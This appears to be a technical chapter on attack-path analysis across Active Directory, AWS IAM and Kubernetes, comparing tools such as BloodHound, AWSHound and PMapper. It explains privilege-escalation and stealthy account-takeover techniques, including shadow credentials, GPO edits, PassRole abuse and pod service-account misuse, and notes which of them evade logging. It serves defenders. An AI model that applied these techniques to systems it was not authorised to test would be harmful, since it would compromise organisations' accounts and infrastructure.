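Version 1.3, released in May 2017, added permissions over directory objects. Some of these let a principal obtain or replace a credential without waiting for anyone to log in. They differ in what the takeover leaves behind and whether the account's real user would notice.

LAPS stores each machine's administrator password in the machine's directory entry, and some people need to read it for their work. The edge ReadLAPSPassword runs from them to the machine. The right to read that part of the entry is enough, and The Hacker Recipes' *ReadLAPSPassword*, a page in a guide for security testers, notes that full control of the entry includes this right. (Newer versions of LAPS can encrypt the password, in which case the reader must also be able to decrypt it.) The reader gains administration of that one machine, which then leads to everyone logged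 in there. Nobody at the machine would notice, because reading the password doesn't change it. According to SpecterOps' *ReadLAPSPassword*, only monitoring directory queries can reveal that someone read it. LAPS therefore replaced the 999,000 edges between machines with far fewer edges from the people who can read the passwords, and the list of those people deserves some care.

**Forcing a new password.** In BloodHound, a ForceChangePassword edge runs from a help desk to each user whose password it may reset. *Reset Password*, documentation from the security vendor Tenable, distinguishes this right from the ability to change a password, which requires knowing the current one. An attacker who resets a password gains the whole account, including its group memberships, but the real user will notice when the old password fails, if not sooner. SpecterOps' *ForceChangePassword* adds that the domain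 controller logs every reset, and that resetting a service account's password may stop the service from working. An attacker who wants to stay hidden might therefore avoid this edge even when it offers the shortest path.

Windows Hello for Business lets people log in with a cryptographic key held on their device instead of a password. The user's directory entry stores the matching public key in an attribute called msDS-KeyCredentialLink. Anyone who can write to that attribute can add their own public key, prove to the KDC that they hold the matching private key, and receive a TGT in the user's name. The AddKeyCredentialLink edge represents this right, and its target may be a user or a computer. Tenable's *Add Key Credential* notes that attackers can use the attribute even if the organisation has never adopted Windows Hello.

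The attacker again gains the whole account, but this time the user's password keeps working and nothing visibly breaks. Changing the password would not lock the attacker out, because the added key does not depend on it. Elastic's *Potential Shadow Credentials added to AD Object* (2022), a rule for detecting the change, describes the result as persistent and stealthy access. According to SpecterOps' *AddKeyCredentialLink*, the domain controller logs the change only if someone has set up auditing on the account's directory entry, although a login with a key may also stand out where people normally use passwords.

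A path search that counts steps treats all three edges as equal. That is right for a defender who only wants to know whether a takeover is possible. It is less helpful to a defender choosing what to monitor, because the victim notices a password reset, while an attacker who reads the password or adds a key may go unnoticed for months.

### Behaviour and configuration

A session edge depends on who is logged in at the time, unlike an edge such as ForceChangePassword, which comes from a setting and lasts until someone changes it. Compass Security's *BloodHound Inner Workings Part 2* (2022) describes three ways BloodHound's collector can find out who is logged in where, but the graph shows only the sessions that were open during collection.

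An intruder can wait for a session to begin. Suppose Dana logs in to PAY1 on one working day in 20, chosen at random. One day's snapshot has at most a 5% chance of containing the edge from PAY1 to Dana. The chance that she logs in at least once in n working days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, so an intruder who controls PAY1 for 20 working days has a 64% chance of catching her, rising to 95% after 60. An occasional login is therefore nearly as useful to a patient attacker as a permanent setting. Real logins are less random, which mostly helps the attacker. SpecterOps observes that people tend to use the same machines for their work, and suggests checking repeatedly for a session that was absent the first time.

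Some sessions hardly depend on user behaviour. A service that runs under a domain account logs in whenever its machine starts, so its session edge is about as stable as a group membership. In Microsoft's experience, most accounts with high privileges across large parts of a Windows network are service accounts, so a machine that runs a service under one of these accounts may give an attacker access to many others.

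Miller and Shapiro's conservative bound would count anyone who may log in to a machine as someone who eventually will, whatever their habits. By default, domain administrators may log in to every machine in the domain, so the graph would have a session edge from each machine to each of them, and every machine would have a path to control of the domain. That bound would be correct, but it would not help anyone decide what to repair. BloodHound instead draws the sessions it has observed. Its paths are more informative, but when it finds no path, that result holds only while people keep to their habits. An organisation can recover part of the bound's guarantee by configuring its ordinary machines to refuse logins from domain administrators. Dana could then not have logged in to PAY1 by mistake, and a reviewer could confirm this from the settings without knowing her habits.

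## Writing to what a more privileged identity runs

Keeping Dana off PAY1 closes only the routes that depend on where she logs in. An intruder can also take over an account by changing something that the account will run. Suppose PAY1 runs a script every night to send salaries to the bank. The script runs under an account called Exporter, which also has administrator rights on several other servers. Omar can edit the script because it is in a shared folder where the help desk keeps its repair tools. If he changes it, PAY1 will run his version that night with all of Exporter's permissions. He doesn't need Exporter's password, and nobody has to log in anywhere unusual.

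The general rule is that if A can write to a resource X, and B will run X, then A can control B. The resulting *write-then-execute edge* runs from A to B. It is real only if three conditions hold:

- The write reaches the copy that runs. If PAY1 copied the script to its own disk last year and runs that copy, editing the original does nothing.
- The run happens, or A can make it happen. A nightly task needs no help, but a script for restoring lost data might sit unused for years. This is the condition that the right to edit a Jamf script fails to meet by itself.
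- Nothing rejects the change in between. PAY1 might refuse scripts without a valid signature, a colleague might have to approve each edit, or the task might name one exact version of the file.

As with the approval setting on a certificate template, these safeguards stop Omar only if he cannot sign scripts or turn off the approval requirement himself. The rule also applies to workflow files in code repositories and files that AI agents share, but Group Policy in Active Directory and Lambda functions in AWS are simpler examples.

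### Editing a Group Policy Object

Active Directory delivers settings to users and computers in bundles called *Group Policy Objects* (GPOs). A GPO can set the desktop background, add a local administrator or schedule a program, so anyone who can edit it can take over every computer that applies it. Administrators link a GPO to the whole domain or to an *organisational unit* (OU), a folder in the directory that holds users, computers and other OUs.

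Suppose Omar belongs to a team that can edit a GPO called Baseline in order to maintain desktop backgrounds. Baseline applies to an OU called Workstations, which contains W12 and 2,999 other machines. In BloodHound, the path runs from the team to Baseline, along a GPLink edge to Workstations, and along a Contains edge to each machine. SpecterOps' documentation pages *GPLink* and *Contains* mark both edges as traversable. Omar already administers W12, and the GPO gives him control of the other 2,999 machines.

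In *A Red Teamer's Guide to GPOs and OUs*, Robbins (2018) writes that domain controllers share the policy files, and each computer compares their version number with that of its cached copy. If the numbers differ, the computer looks up the new settings and applies them. According to x7331, an unsigned notebook on Windows security, computers do this when they start, when someone logs in, and about every 90 minutes in the background. The edit therefore reaches the copy that runs without Omar having to trigger anything. Robbins' account includes no signature check or approval.

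A GPO doesn't always apply to everything below its link. An OU can block inheritance, which keeps out GPOs linked further up the tree unless an administrator has marked their links as enforced. Two filters can also narrow the scope. One lists the principals that the GPO applies to, and the other checks a property of each computer, such as its Windows version. In Robbins' experience, links and blocks alone determine where a GPO applies in at least 95% of cases.

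Omar can remove some of these limits but not others. In 2025 BloodHound briefly had an edge called GPOAppliesTo, which ignored both filters because, as SpecterOps explains, someone who controls the GPO can change them. The edge did respect blocked inheritance, which is set on the OU. Microsoft documents that the GPO's link and its enforced mark are also stored on the OU or domain, so editing Baseline doesn't change the block or the link. The security tester simondotsh (2022), who wrote about false paths in BloodHound, considers blocks mostly unimportant because an attacker could enforce the GPO, but enforcing it requires permission to write to the link.

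BloodHound represents that permission with a separate edge, WriteGPLink. Its holder can leave Baseline untouched and choose a different GPO for the machines to run. According to SpecterOps, the attacker can also enforce the new link to get past any block below it, and a more complicated variant works without control of any existing GPO. Whether B runs X is thus often a setting that somebody can write, and an analysis that checks only who can edit X will miss the people who can write that setting.

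### Replacing a Lambda function's code

AWS Lambda runs short programs called functions whenever something triggers them. Each function has an *execution role*, and its code acts with that role's permissions, so anyone who replaces the code can use those permissions. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) introduces a free collector that represents this path in BloodHound with two edges. AWS_CanUpdateLambdaCode goes from a principal to a function, and AWS_RunsAs goes from the function to its execution role.

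In SpecterOps' demonstration, a user's only permission is to replace the code of functions tagged Environment=dev. One such function runs as a role that can send commands to a server, and the server has its own role. More steps lead to the account that manages the whole organisation. AWSHound keeps the tag condition on the first edge, where an analyst can check it. This matters because the condition limits the user only if they cannot put the same tag on other functions.

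New code in a Lambda function does not always run. It replaces the function's current version, but a team can also publish numbered versions that nobody can alter, and callers that use one of those will not run the new code. An attacker with permission to call the function directly (a separate AWSHound edge, AWS_CanInvokeLambdaFunction) can still run the current version. Lambda can also reject code that lacks an approved signature. AWSHound's summary of the Lambda data it collects mentions neither published versions nor signing rules, so its path from code to role probably does not account for either.

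An organisation can close a similar route and leave this one open. SpecterOps gives the example of a deployment role whose policies let it create functions, replace their code, and pass any role to a new function. Its *permissions boundary*, a cap on what those policies can grant, omits the right to pass roles. The deployment role therefore cannot create a function that runs as an administrator, and SpecterOps rightly removes that path. But the boundary still allows it to replace the code of any function, so if an existing function in the account already runs as an administrator, the deployment role can take over that administrator without needing to pass a role.

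CloudFormation, AWS's service for building infrastructure from templates, can use a privileged role to deploy a *stack*, the set of resources built from one template. Anyone allowed to update the stack effectively has that role's permissions.

### A node for the resource, or one edge past it

AWSHound represents the function as a node. PMapper, an older tool, connects principals directly to other principals, according to SpecterOps. In such a graph, a developer who can replace the function's code has one edge to its execution role, and the path omits the function unless the tool records it as a property of that edge.

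Either encoding can express the basic rule. An ordinary path search can combine the two edges here because one ends at the function and the other starts there. GetChanges and GetChangesAll needed a composite edge because neither leads to the other.

Collapsing the two edges into one removes the functions from the graph, so it no longer shows where to make a repair. Suppose that 20 developers can replace the code of five functions, all of which run as a role called Reporter. With functions as nodes, the graph has 100 edges from developers to functions and five from functions to Reporter. The collapsed graph has only 20 edges and is easier to read. But if an administrator withdraws the developers' rights over one function, all 20 edges remain because the developers can still change the other four. The larger graph would show all five functions, and the administrator might find, after checking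 what each one does, that only one needs Reporter's permissions. The administrator could then give the other four a weaker role and restrict who may edit the fifth.

With Group Policy, collapsing also makes the graph bigger. If 12 people can edit Baseline, the uncollapsed graph has 12 edges into the GPO, one GPLink edge, and 3,000 Contains edges. The collapsed graph has 36,000 edges from editors to machines (12 × 3,000). These look like 36,000 separate problems, but they all come from one overly long list of editors.

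Inherited permissions raise the same difficulty. A help desk may get the right to reset passwords through one entry on an OU, but BloodHound has always drawn this as an edge to each user, as an attacker would see it. SpecterOps' *BloodHound v8* (2025) announced that the tool would also track inheritance, which helps an administrator find the OU entry that needs to change.

A resource node can itself cause errors, because the search will join any edge into the node with any edge out of it, even if the two don't belong together. Suppose Baseline had an unenforced link to the whole domain, a second GPO called Passwords had an enforced one, and an OU called Servers, which contains PAY1, blocked inheritance. Only Passwords would apply to PAY1, but both GPOs would lead there through the same Contains edges, from the domain to Servers and from Servers to PAY1. Making both edges traversable would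 create a false path from Baseline, but making either one non-traversable would remove the real path from Passwords. Robbins works through a nearly identical case, which BloodHound 1.5 handled with a special query that checks the link and the OUs together.

The Contains edge also causes false paths because it represents permissions that can pass from an OU or other container to the objects inside it. simondotsh found a path in which a group controlled the container that holds Domain Admins, and so appeared to control Domain Admins. Windows prevents this by resetting the permissions of protected groups like Domain Admins, every 60 minutes by default, from a template that blocks inherited permissions. Without a closer look at the data, simondotsh would have reported about twice as many users with a path to domain administration as there were. Contains also leads from an OU to the groups in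 it, although a GPO applies only to users and computers. The graph would therefore show an unusable path from a GPO to a group if the GPO's OU held the group but none of its members.

simondotsh removed the false paths by deleting the Contains edges to protected objects and drawing direct edges from the GPOs instead. However, the new edges no longer showed where each GPO was linked. Each also counted as a single step, so they would appear more often in shortest-path results.

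BloodHound's developers tried a similar exchange for the whole directory in version 7.6. According to SpecterOps, they made Contains non-traversable and added direct edges, including GPOAppliesTo, from each GPO to every user and computer it affected. A panel still showed where the links were, so a reader could find the place to repair. They reverted the change in version 8.0, in July 2025, which SpecterOps attributes to performance issues. SpecterOps doesn't identify the edges responsible in the release notes, but the number of direct edges may be the reason. If 30 GPOs each apply to 20,000 accounts, the graph needs 600,000 direct edges instead of 30 GPLink edges.

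Another design would keep a separate copy of the OU tree for each meaning. Enforced links would lead into a copy without blocks, and other links into a copy that lacks the edge into each blocking OU. Permissions would lead into a copy that leaves out protected objects. No path could then switch between meanings partway. In the example with 20,000 accounts, the three copies would need about 60,000 edges, a tenth as many as the direct edges. However, the map would have three nodes for every OU, which would confuse most readers unless the interface merged them.

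### What the access lists leave out

A write edge usually comes from an access list, but the execution relation comes from another source. The access list for Omar's shared folder shows who may change the script, but not that PAY1 runs it at night as Exporter. A tool that read only permissions would find that Omar can write to a file, which looks harmless.

A collector can easily read the execution relation for Group Policy and Lambda because the directory holds the GPO links and AWS holds each function's role. But administrators can also link a GPO to a *site*, which covers computers by their network addresses, so moving a laptop to another office may change who can control it. Scheduled tasks are harder to collect because each machine keeps its own list. Deployment software also has its own settings, often under another team's control.

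Some execution relations appear only in code. If a Lambda function downloads and runs a file when it starts, whoever can write to that file controls the execution role. AWSHound does not collect function code, so its graph would not connect the file to the role. AWSHound also leaves out CloudFormation templates, which may refer to scripts stored elsewhere.

Habits are even harder to collect. Suppose Dana runs a clean-up script from the shared folder on the first Monday of each month. No scheduler entry or setting connects the script to her. If the company records which programs start under each account, a month of records should include one run, but it would probably miss a script she runs once a year. An analyst could assume that Dana might run any file she can read, but then almost everyone who can write to a shared folder would have an edge to her. Asking Dana may be more useful, since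 she might remember a script that no collector would find.

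## Deciding whether one cloud identity can take over another

In Active Directory, one access-list entry that lets Omar reset Ines's password is usually enough for an edge from him to her. In AWS, one policy may allow Omar to use a powerful role while another, often controlled by a different team, cancels that permission. A tool therefore has to reproduce AWS's access decision before it can draw an edge. According to SpecterOps, that decision depends on who is making the request, the action, the resource, and the circumstances, such as the caller's network address.

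Suppose Omar also has a user in the company's AWS account. (An AWS account is a container for resources, with its own users, roles and policies. Large companies combine hundreds of accounts into an *organization*.) The same account contains Reporter, the role that runs the five Lambda functions. Reporter can read Archive, a *bucket* (a store in AWS's S3 service) that holds old payroll files. Several kinds of policy determine whether the graph should have an edge from Omar to Reporter.

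### Policies that grant and policies that limit

AWS refuses nearly every request by default. A request succeeds only if some policy allows it, and one explicit deny overrides every allow (AWS, 2025).

| Kind of policy | What it applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | A user, group or role | Grants permissions |
| Resource policy | One resource, such as a bucket, function or role | Grants permissions to the principals it names |
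| Permissions boundary | A user or role | Caps what identity policies grant |
| Service control policy | The principals in one or more accounts | Caps what they can do |
| Resource control policy | The resources in one or more accounts | Caps what anyone can do to them |
| Session policy | One temporary session | Caps what the session can do |

If the resource has no policy of its own, a principal's effective permissions are (I ∩ B ∩ S) − D, where I is what the identity policies allow, B is what the permissions boundary allows, S is what the service control policies allow, and D is everything that at least one policy explicitly denies. Resource control policies and session policies narrow the set further in the same way.

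I is a union, because an allow in any of Omar's own policies or his groups' policies is enough. S is harder to compute because a company can set service control policies for the whole organization, for a group of accounts, and for a single account. According to SpecterOps, allows at the same level are combined, but an action must be allowed at every level. If the top level allows everything, the group of accounts allows S3 and Lambda, and the account allows Lambda and EC2 (AWS's virtual machines), only Lambda is allowed at all three levels.

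### Assuming a role and passing a role

Omar could take over Reporter by *assuming* it, which means AWS gives him temporary credentials for the role. These expire after an hour by default, but he can request new ones, so the edge lasts as long as the policies that allow it.

Omar could also *pass* the Reporter role to a service. Whoever creates a Lambda function chooses the role it runs under, and needs the iam:PassRole permission to do so. If Omar can create a function, pass Reporter to it and get it to run, his code acts as Reporter even if he isn't allowed to assume the role himself.

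SRA, a security consultancy, notes that an edge of this kind requires the attacker to hold both iam:PassRole and the service's own permission, such as the right to create a function. The role must also trust the service, a prerequisite that Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) lists for the equivalent attack through EC2. SRA adds that AWS does not officially document which actions require iam:PassRole. Tool developers have to identify these actions themselves, and their graphs will lack edges for any service they overlook.

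SpecterOps' deployment role, whose boundary leaves out iam:PassRole, shows how the intersection works:

| Permission | In the identity policy | In the boundary | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a Lambda function | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replace a function's code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pass a role (iam:PassRole) | Yes | No | No |
| Create log groups and write logs | No | Yes | No |

Judging by the identity policy alone, the role can create a function that runs as an administrator. A tool that reads only identity policies would draw that false edge, but AWSHound doesn't. The result also omits the logging permissions, because a boundary doesn't grant permissions. A reviewer could easily misjudge this case because neither policy contains a deny and the boundary never mentions iam:PassRole. If someone adds that permission to the boundary, the edge will appear in the next run, so it also matters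 who can edit or remove the boundary.

### When the resource has a policy of its own

A bucket, a function and a role can each have a resource policy. A role's is called its *trust policy*, and it determines who may assume the role. How AWS combines the resource policy with the requester's identity policy depends on the resource and on whether both are in the same account:

| Action | Within one account | Across accounts |
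|---|---|---|
| Use an S3 bucket | Either policy can grant access | Both must allow it |
| Use a Lambda function | Either policy can grant access | Both must allow it |
| Assume a role | The trust policy must allow it, and the identity policy must too unless the trust policy names the principal directly | Both must allow it |

Omar can therefore read Archive if the bucket's policy names him, even if none of his own policies mention it, so someone reviewing only his policies would miss this access.

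When a request crosses accounts, AWS evaluates it once in each account, and both evaluations must allow it. In an example from AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*, a developer tries to save a file to another account's log bucket. The request fails because his role explicitly denies access to log buckets. His request to save to the production bucket succeeds because his role's policy and the bucket's policy both allow it.

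AWS's *AssumeRole* describes the exception for role assumption. Omar needs permission of his own if Reporter's trust policy trusts the whole account, but not if it names his user. SpecterOps describes a simpler rule for AWSHound, in which the role's trust policy and the user's own policy must both allow the assumption, even within one account. Taken literally, that rule would omit the edge from Omar to Reporter when only the trust policy names him, although AWS would let him assume the role. The code may handle this case, but it would be worth testing.

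Resource policies can also bypass a permissions boundary. If Archive's policy grants access directly to a user in the same account, AWS does not require the user's boundary to allow it, although an explicit deny would still block it. The boundary does limit a grant to a role, but not a grant to one session of that role. These rules are obscure even to specialists. *Diving Deeply into IAM Policy Evaluation* (Dahan, 2022) quotes one who wanted AWS to publish a conference presentation on the subject and link to it from the documentation.

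Trust between accounts is often broad. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) points out that trusting an account can mean trusting every principal in it, including any created after the policy. Each principal still needs permission from its own account, but an attacker who controls that account's administrator can create a principal and give it that permission. AWS suggests narrowing such trust with an *external ID*, a string that the caller must supply. In the demonstration for AWSHound, a server's role in one account can read the stored external ID for a role in the next account, so the external ID doesn't stop the attacker.

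AWSHound uses a different procedure for encryption keys in AWS's key service, starting with the key's own policy. If that policy doesn't decide the request but delegates authority to the account, AWSHound checks the identity policies, and then any separate grants on the key. It currently does this only within one account, so it adds no edge when a key policy allows access from another account. None of its edges to keys are traversable, because decrypting data does not give an attacker control of another identity.

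### PMapper

According to SpecterOps, AWS's own policy simulator evaluates one action for one principal in one account at a time. PMapper (Principal Mapper), by Erik Steringer of the security firm NCC Group, also searches for chains of access. In its graph, the nodes are the users and roles in an account, and an edge runs from A to B if A can authenticate as B.

*IAM-Deescalate*, from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains this with a graph of five principals. User A may assume role B. Role B may create an access key or a new password for user C, and may pass role D to a virtual machine that it controls. C and D are administrators. A has no direct edge to either, but can reach both through B. User E has no edges because it can't authenticate as any other principal, and no other principal can authenticate as E.

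PMapper decides whether each edge exists by evaluating the policies with its own simulator, which runs on the user's computer and does not call AWS's simulator. It then marks a principal as an administrator if that principal can effectively perform every operation on every resource, and reports each non-administrator that has a path to an administrator.

If an analyst asks whether Omar can read Archive, PMapper checks his permissions and then those of every principal he can reach, so the query in effect tests his reachable authority. If Omar had no access to Archive but could start a virtual machine that runs as Reporter, the query would show that he can read the files through Reporter. According to DEF CON's *Principal Mapper (PMapper)*, these queries catch risks that several other tools cannot.

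PMapper added support for permissions boundaries and service control policies, which limit what an identity can do, only in version 1.1.0. Steringer announced that version in *Tool Release* (2021) on 29 March 2021, while the first release listed by Ecosyste.ms, an index of software packages, dates from September 2019. The latest release, 1.1.5, came out on 13 January 2022. According to NCC Group's *Releases*, it fixed the handling of explicit denies in group policies, so earlier versions could get even that basic rule wrong. Version 1.1.5 also added a query for principals that have administrator-level permissions without the usual administrator policy, such as those that can give themselves unlimited permissions.

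It is safer to treat PMapper as unmaintained, although NCC Group has not archived it and the last recorded change to its repository was in August 2024. According to haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026), the tool doesn't run on Python 3.10 or later, and reports of this fault have been open for years. ramimac.me's *An AWS IAM Security Tooling Reference [2024]* (2024) mentions a more recently maintained fork, which also has a query for access from outside the account.

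### AWSHound

AWSHound, which SpecterOps introduced in August 2026, works in three stages:

- **Collect.** It reads the configuration of one or more accounts without changing anything. To cover a whole organization, it assumes a role in each account. If it can't enter an account, it records the failure and moves on.
- **Process.** It expands wildcards into the names of actual AWS actions, applies the boundaries, service control policies and denies, and then combines the result with any resource policy. Only a request that AWS would apparently allow becomes an edge for that capability.
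- **Emit.** It writes the nodes and edges to a file that BloodHound can load and search.

The graph loses real edges if the collector skips an account, and it gains false ones if the collector can't read the service control policies, because their limits are not applied. S3 collection is off by default because it is usually the slowest part, so a default run might find the edge from Omar to Reporter but leave out Archive.

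AWSHound has 156 kinds of edge, but only 36 are traversable, meaning that the path search follows them. AWS_Trusts, which records that a role's trust policy names a principal, is not traversable because that principal may have no permission to assume the role. The traversable edge is AWS_CanAssumeRole, which AWSHound draws only after checking both the trust policy and the principal's own policy. The other 120 kinds are still useful for questions such as which roles trust an outside company, even if no one there can currently assume them.

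AWSHound uses a composite edge called AWS_CanCreateAndAssumeAdminRole to represent an attack that needs no existing powerful role. A principal with iam:CreateRole, iam:AttachRolePolicy and sts:AssumeRole can create a role that trusts it, attach the administrator policy to that role, and assume it. With iam:CreateRole alone, an attacker gets only a role with no permissions. On its own, iam:AttachRolePolicy helps only if the attacker can already use some role, and sts:AssumeRole helps only if a role already trusts the attacker. The edge is traversable and stores the contributing permissions and policies so that an administrator can see what to remove.

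The edge points to the account, since the new role does not exist yet. Another traversable edge, AWS_Contains, leads from the account to what it holds, so a path can continue. The new role can have permissions that its creator lacks. A boundary applies only to the user or role it is set on, so it does not automatically limit roles that its holder creates. The account's service control policies still apply to the new role and might block some actions even for an administrator.

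SpecterOps reports that a run on an organization with over 500 accounts produced about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges in about 15 minutes of processing. Each node has about 66 edges on average, but the path search uses only the traversable ones. These are the developers' own figures for size and speed, and they do not measure how many of the edges were correct.

### Conditions that depend on the request

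Suppose that Omar may assume Reporter only if he has just confirmed his login with a second factor, such as a code from his phone. The snapshot contains this condition but not his future request, so an offline tool can't tell whether the condition will hold. It needs a third value, "unknown", alongside true and false. AWSHound handles the three values as follows:

| Condition | On an allow | On a deny |
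|---|---|---|
| True | The allow applies | The deny applies |
| Unknown | AWSHound keeps the allow | AWSHound ignores the deny |
| False | The allow does not apply | The deny does not apply |

The graph therefore has an edge from Omar to Reporter, with the condition stored on it. If a service control policy also denied requests from outside the office, the edge would remain. Keeping it is sensible for a defender, since an intruder might be working from W12, inside the office, and might have persuaded Omar to confirm the login. Miller and Shapiro make the same choice in their conservative bound, which treats whatever might happen as possible.

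This approach produces more false paths, some of which require conditions that can each be met separately but not together. Suppose Reporter's trust policy accepts requests only from the company's data centre, while the service control policy denies requests from anywhere but the office. No address satisfies both, but AWSHound's rules would keep the unknown allow and ignore the unknown deny. A program could rule out the edge by treating the address as a variable and searching for a value that satisfies both policies. Tools based on formal logic already exist for AWS permissions, including AWS's Zelkova and an open-source tool that ramimac.me credits to Mohit Gupta.

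AWSHound makes an exception for encryption keys. If it cannot collect a key's policy, it treats the policy as allowing nothing, so the graph may lack a real edge to that key.

Some conditions can be evaluated offline. Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable*, a comparison of four AWS analysers in September 2021, describes two test roles whose conditions depend on when AWS issued the caller's credentials. For new credentials, one condition is always true because it requires a time after the start of 2020, and the other is always false because it requires a time before it. None of the four tools handled conditions automatically, although PMapper let an analyst supply values for a single query.

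### Tests on deliberately vulnerable accounts

Bishop Fox's comparison used a kit, also called IAM Vulnerable, that fills an AWS account with known mistakes. At the time it had 31 ways for a principal to gain administrator access. Spencer Gietzen had documented 21 of them in 2018, and the kit's creator, Seth Art, added ten. Splitting the published results between these groups changes the ranking:

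| Analyser | Gietzen's 21 | Ten later additions | All 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMapper | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Pacu | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Cloudsplaining | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| AWSPX | 13 | 1 | 14 |

PMapper found the most paths, but Pacu found all the older ones. Art, now at Datadog, writes that he found most of his additions by reading PMapper's source code, so the test favours PMapper. The table also counts only the simplest form of each path. PMapper had other advantages in a real account. It was the only one of the four tools to consider service control policies, and only PMapper and AWSPX followed chains of more than one step.

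Unit 42 repeated the test with the same 31 paths and a newer PMapper, which found 24. Pacu and Cloudsplaining again found 21 and 19. Unit 42 then used its own tool to add explicit denies that blocked the 24 paths PMapper had found, and ran all three analysers again. Cloudsplaining still reported the same 19 paths, 14 of which no longer worked, because it evaluates each policy separately and doesn't account for a new policy cancelling an old one. *SkyEye* (2025) argues that nobody can accurately determine a principal's permissions without considering all the layers together, and this result supports that. Pacu reported only five paths, all of which still worked. PMapper reported no false paths, but that isn't much evidence of accuracy, since Unit 42's tool had used PMapper to decide what to block.

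The haitmg.pl comparison, from April 2026, tested five tools on 57 paths. The tester wrote one of the tools, cloud-audit, and took 25 of the paths from its catalogue, as the article openly says. On the other 32 paths, which came from IAM Vulnerable, the results were:

| Tool | Paths found, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Prowler | 31 |
| cloud-audit | 28 |
| Cloudsplaining | 20 |
| PMapper | 14 |
| CloudFox | 1 |

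PMapper's 2026 result is hard to reconcile with Unit 42's from 2022, since both tests used version 1.1.5 and shared 31 paths. Eleven of the paths that PMapper found in 2022 are marked as missed in 2026, and one that it missed in 2022 is marked as found. The 2026 tester matched names in the tools' output automatically, and warns that this method is noisy. Matching first gave CloudFox 36 of the 57 paths, which a correction reduced to four. The article's text also says PMapper found paths through two services, Glue and Data Pipeline, that the article's table marks as missed. PMapper's true score on these paths is therefore uncertain.

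Whether a tool has missed a path can be debatable. Cloud-audit ignores the permission to attach a policy to a role unless the same principal can also assume that role, which is counted as a miss in the 2026 table. Ignoring the permission is right for a user who can't assume any role, because that user gains nothing from strengthening one. But a role with the same permission could attach the administrator policy to itself. IAM Vulnerable creates both a user and a role for each path, so a result marked "missed" in the table can be correct for the user and wrong for the role. A test that counts only missed paths also favors tools that report every dangerous permission, even if nobody can exploit it.

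The list of known paths keeps growing as AWS adds services. By December 2025, Datadog had catalogued 65 paths, including 27 (42%) that none of the open-source tools it evaluated detected. An unmaintained analyser will therefore miss more paths each year, even if its policy simulator makes no mistakes.

None of these comparisons included AWSHound, which appeared four months after the latest one. SpecterOps also sells an AWS extension for BloodHound and says it keeps false positives "near zero", but its announcement gives no test results. A useful test would plant real paths across several accounts, along with close imitations such as the deployment role and its boundary, and count both the real paths a tool misses and the imitations it reports as real.

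## Escalation paths in Kubernetes clusters

Kubernetes has a much simpler permission system than AWS. Its *role-based access control* (RBAC) has no denies, boundaries or conditions, so a principal's permissions are the union of everything it has been granted. A tool can easily list them accurately, but the list is a poor guide to reachable authority because several ordinary-looking permissions let their holder act as another principal.

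Suppose Omar's company has a Kubernetes cluster in AWS that runs Claims, a website where staff upload expense receipts. Kubernetes runs Claims in a *pod*, a group of one or more containers (programs packaged with the files they need). The pod runs on one of the cluster's machines, which Kubernetes confusingly calls *nodes*. Claims is in the Finance *namespace*, a named part of the cluster that holds pods and other objects.

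Every pod acts as a *service account* from its own namespace, and by default Kubernetes puts a token for that account in the pod's files. Anyone who breaks into the pod can use the token. The graph therefore needs an *acts-as edge*, which runs from a workload or agent to the identity it acts under. A Kubernetes *role* is a list of permissions, each combining a verb with a kind of object, such as "create pods". A *binding* grants a role to users, groups or service accounts, either in one namespace or across the cluster. The cluster-admin role includes every permission.

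### What the right to create a pod includes

Claims starts a short-lived pod to convert each receipt, so its service account, `claims`, has permission to create pods in the Finance namespace. That namespace also contains `installer`, the service account that installs software throughout the cluster. The creator of a pod chooses its service account, and RBAC does not check whether the creator has permission over that account. An intruder in Claims can therefore start a pod that runs as `installer`. RBAC has no equivalent of `iam:PassRole`, the permission the intruder would need in AWS to give a new Lambda function a more powerful role.

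The right to create pods in a namespace thus justifies a traversable edge to every service account there. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, the project's own guidance, warns about this and recommends treating boundaries within a namespace as weak. It also covers these permissions:

| Permission | What the holder can control | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Read Secrets, the objects that hold passwords and keys | Any identity whose credential is in one | The credential still works |
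| Request tokens for service accounts | Those service accounts | None |
| Impersonate | The users, groups or service accounts it covers | None |
| Create or change a role | Any permission the holder adds to a role it has | The "escalate" verb on that role |
| Create a binding | Any role the holder binds to itself | The "bind" verb on that role |
| Create certificate requests | Any user, including Kubernetes' own components | The right to approve requests for login certificates |

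The right to list Secrets sounds as if it reveals only their names, but the reply includes their contents.

The last three rows need composite edges. Kubernetes normally stops principals from creating roles or bindings that grant more than they already have, unless they hold the "escalate" or "bind" permission. *ROLE BIND*, a documentation page for KubeHound, Datadog's Kubernetes attack-path tool, therefore lists both the right to create a binding and the right to bind the role as requirements.

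The second condition is easy to forget. Red Hat's *Why your RBAC linter misses privilege escalation chains* (2026) describes a service account that can create cluster-wide bindings, and claims that an intruder could use it to become cluster-admin. But the role in the example includes neither "bind" nor "escalate", so Kubernetes should refuse to bind the account to cluster-admin, and the path is false. The account is still dangerous because it can read every Secret in the cluster, and one of them may hold an administrator's credential. IBM's *Bloodhound-Kube*, which introduces a Kubernetes collector for BloodHound, gives a similar example in which a service account that can create bindings might grant itself a stronger role, and doesn't mention the second condition either.

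### From a pod to the machine under it

The permissions in the table work through the *API server*, the program that receives requests to read or change the cluster. An intruder may also break out of a container and take over the machine it runs on, whatever the container's service account is allowed to do. Containers on one machine share its operating system, so their isolation depends on that system having no exploitable flaws and on how the administrator configured the containers. For example, KubeHound draws one of its escape edges if a pod runs as privileged, which removes most of the isolation, and shares the machine's process list.

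An intruder who controls a machine also controls every pod on it and can use those pods' service-account tokens. The edges from a machine to its pods depend on where Kubernetes has placed the pods, so they can change from hour to hour, much like session edges. A *DaemonSet* is more predictable because it keeps one pod on every machine. If it uses a powerful service account, an intruder can gain that power by escaping from any container in the cluster.

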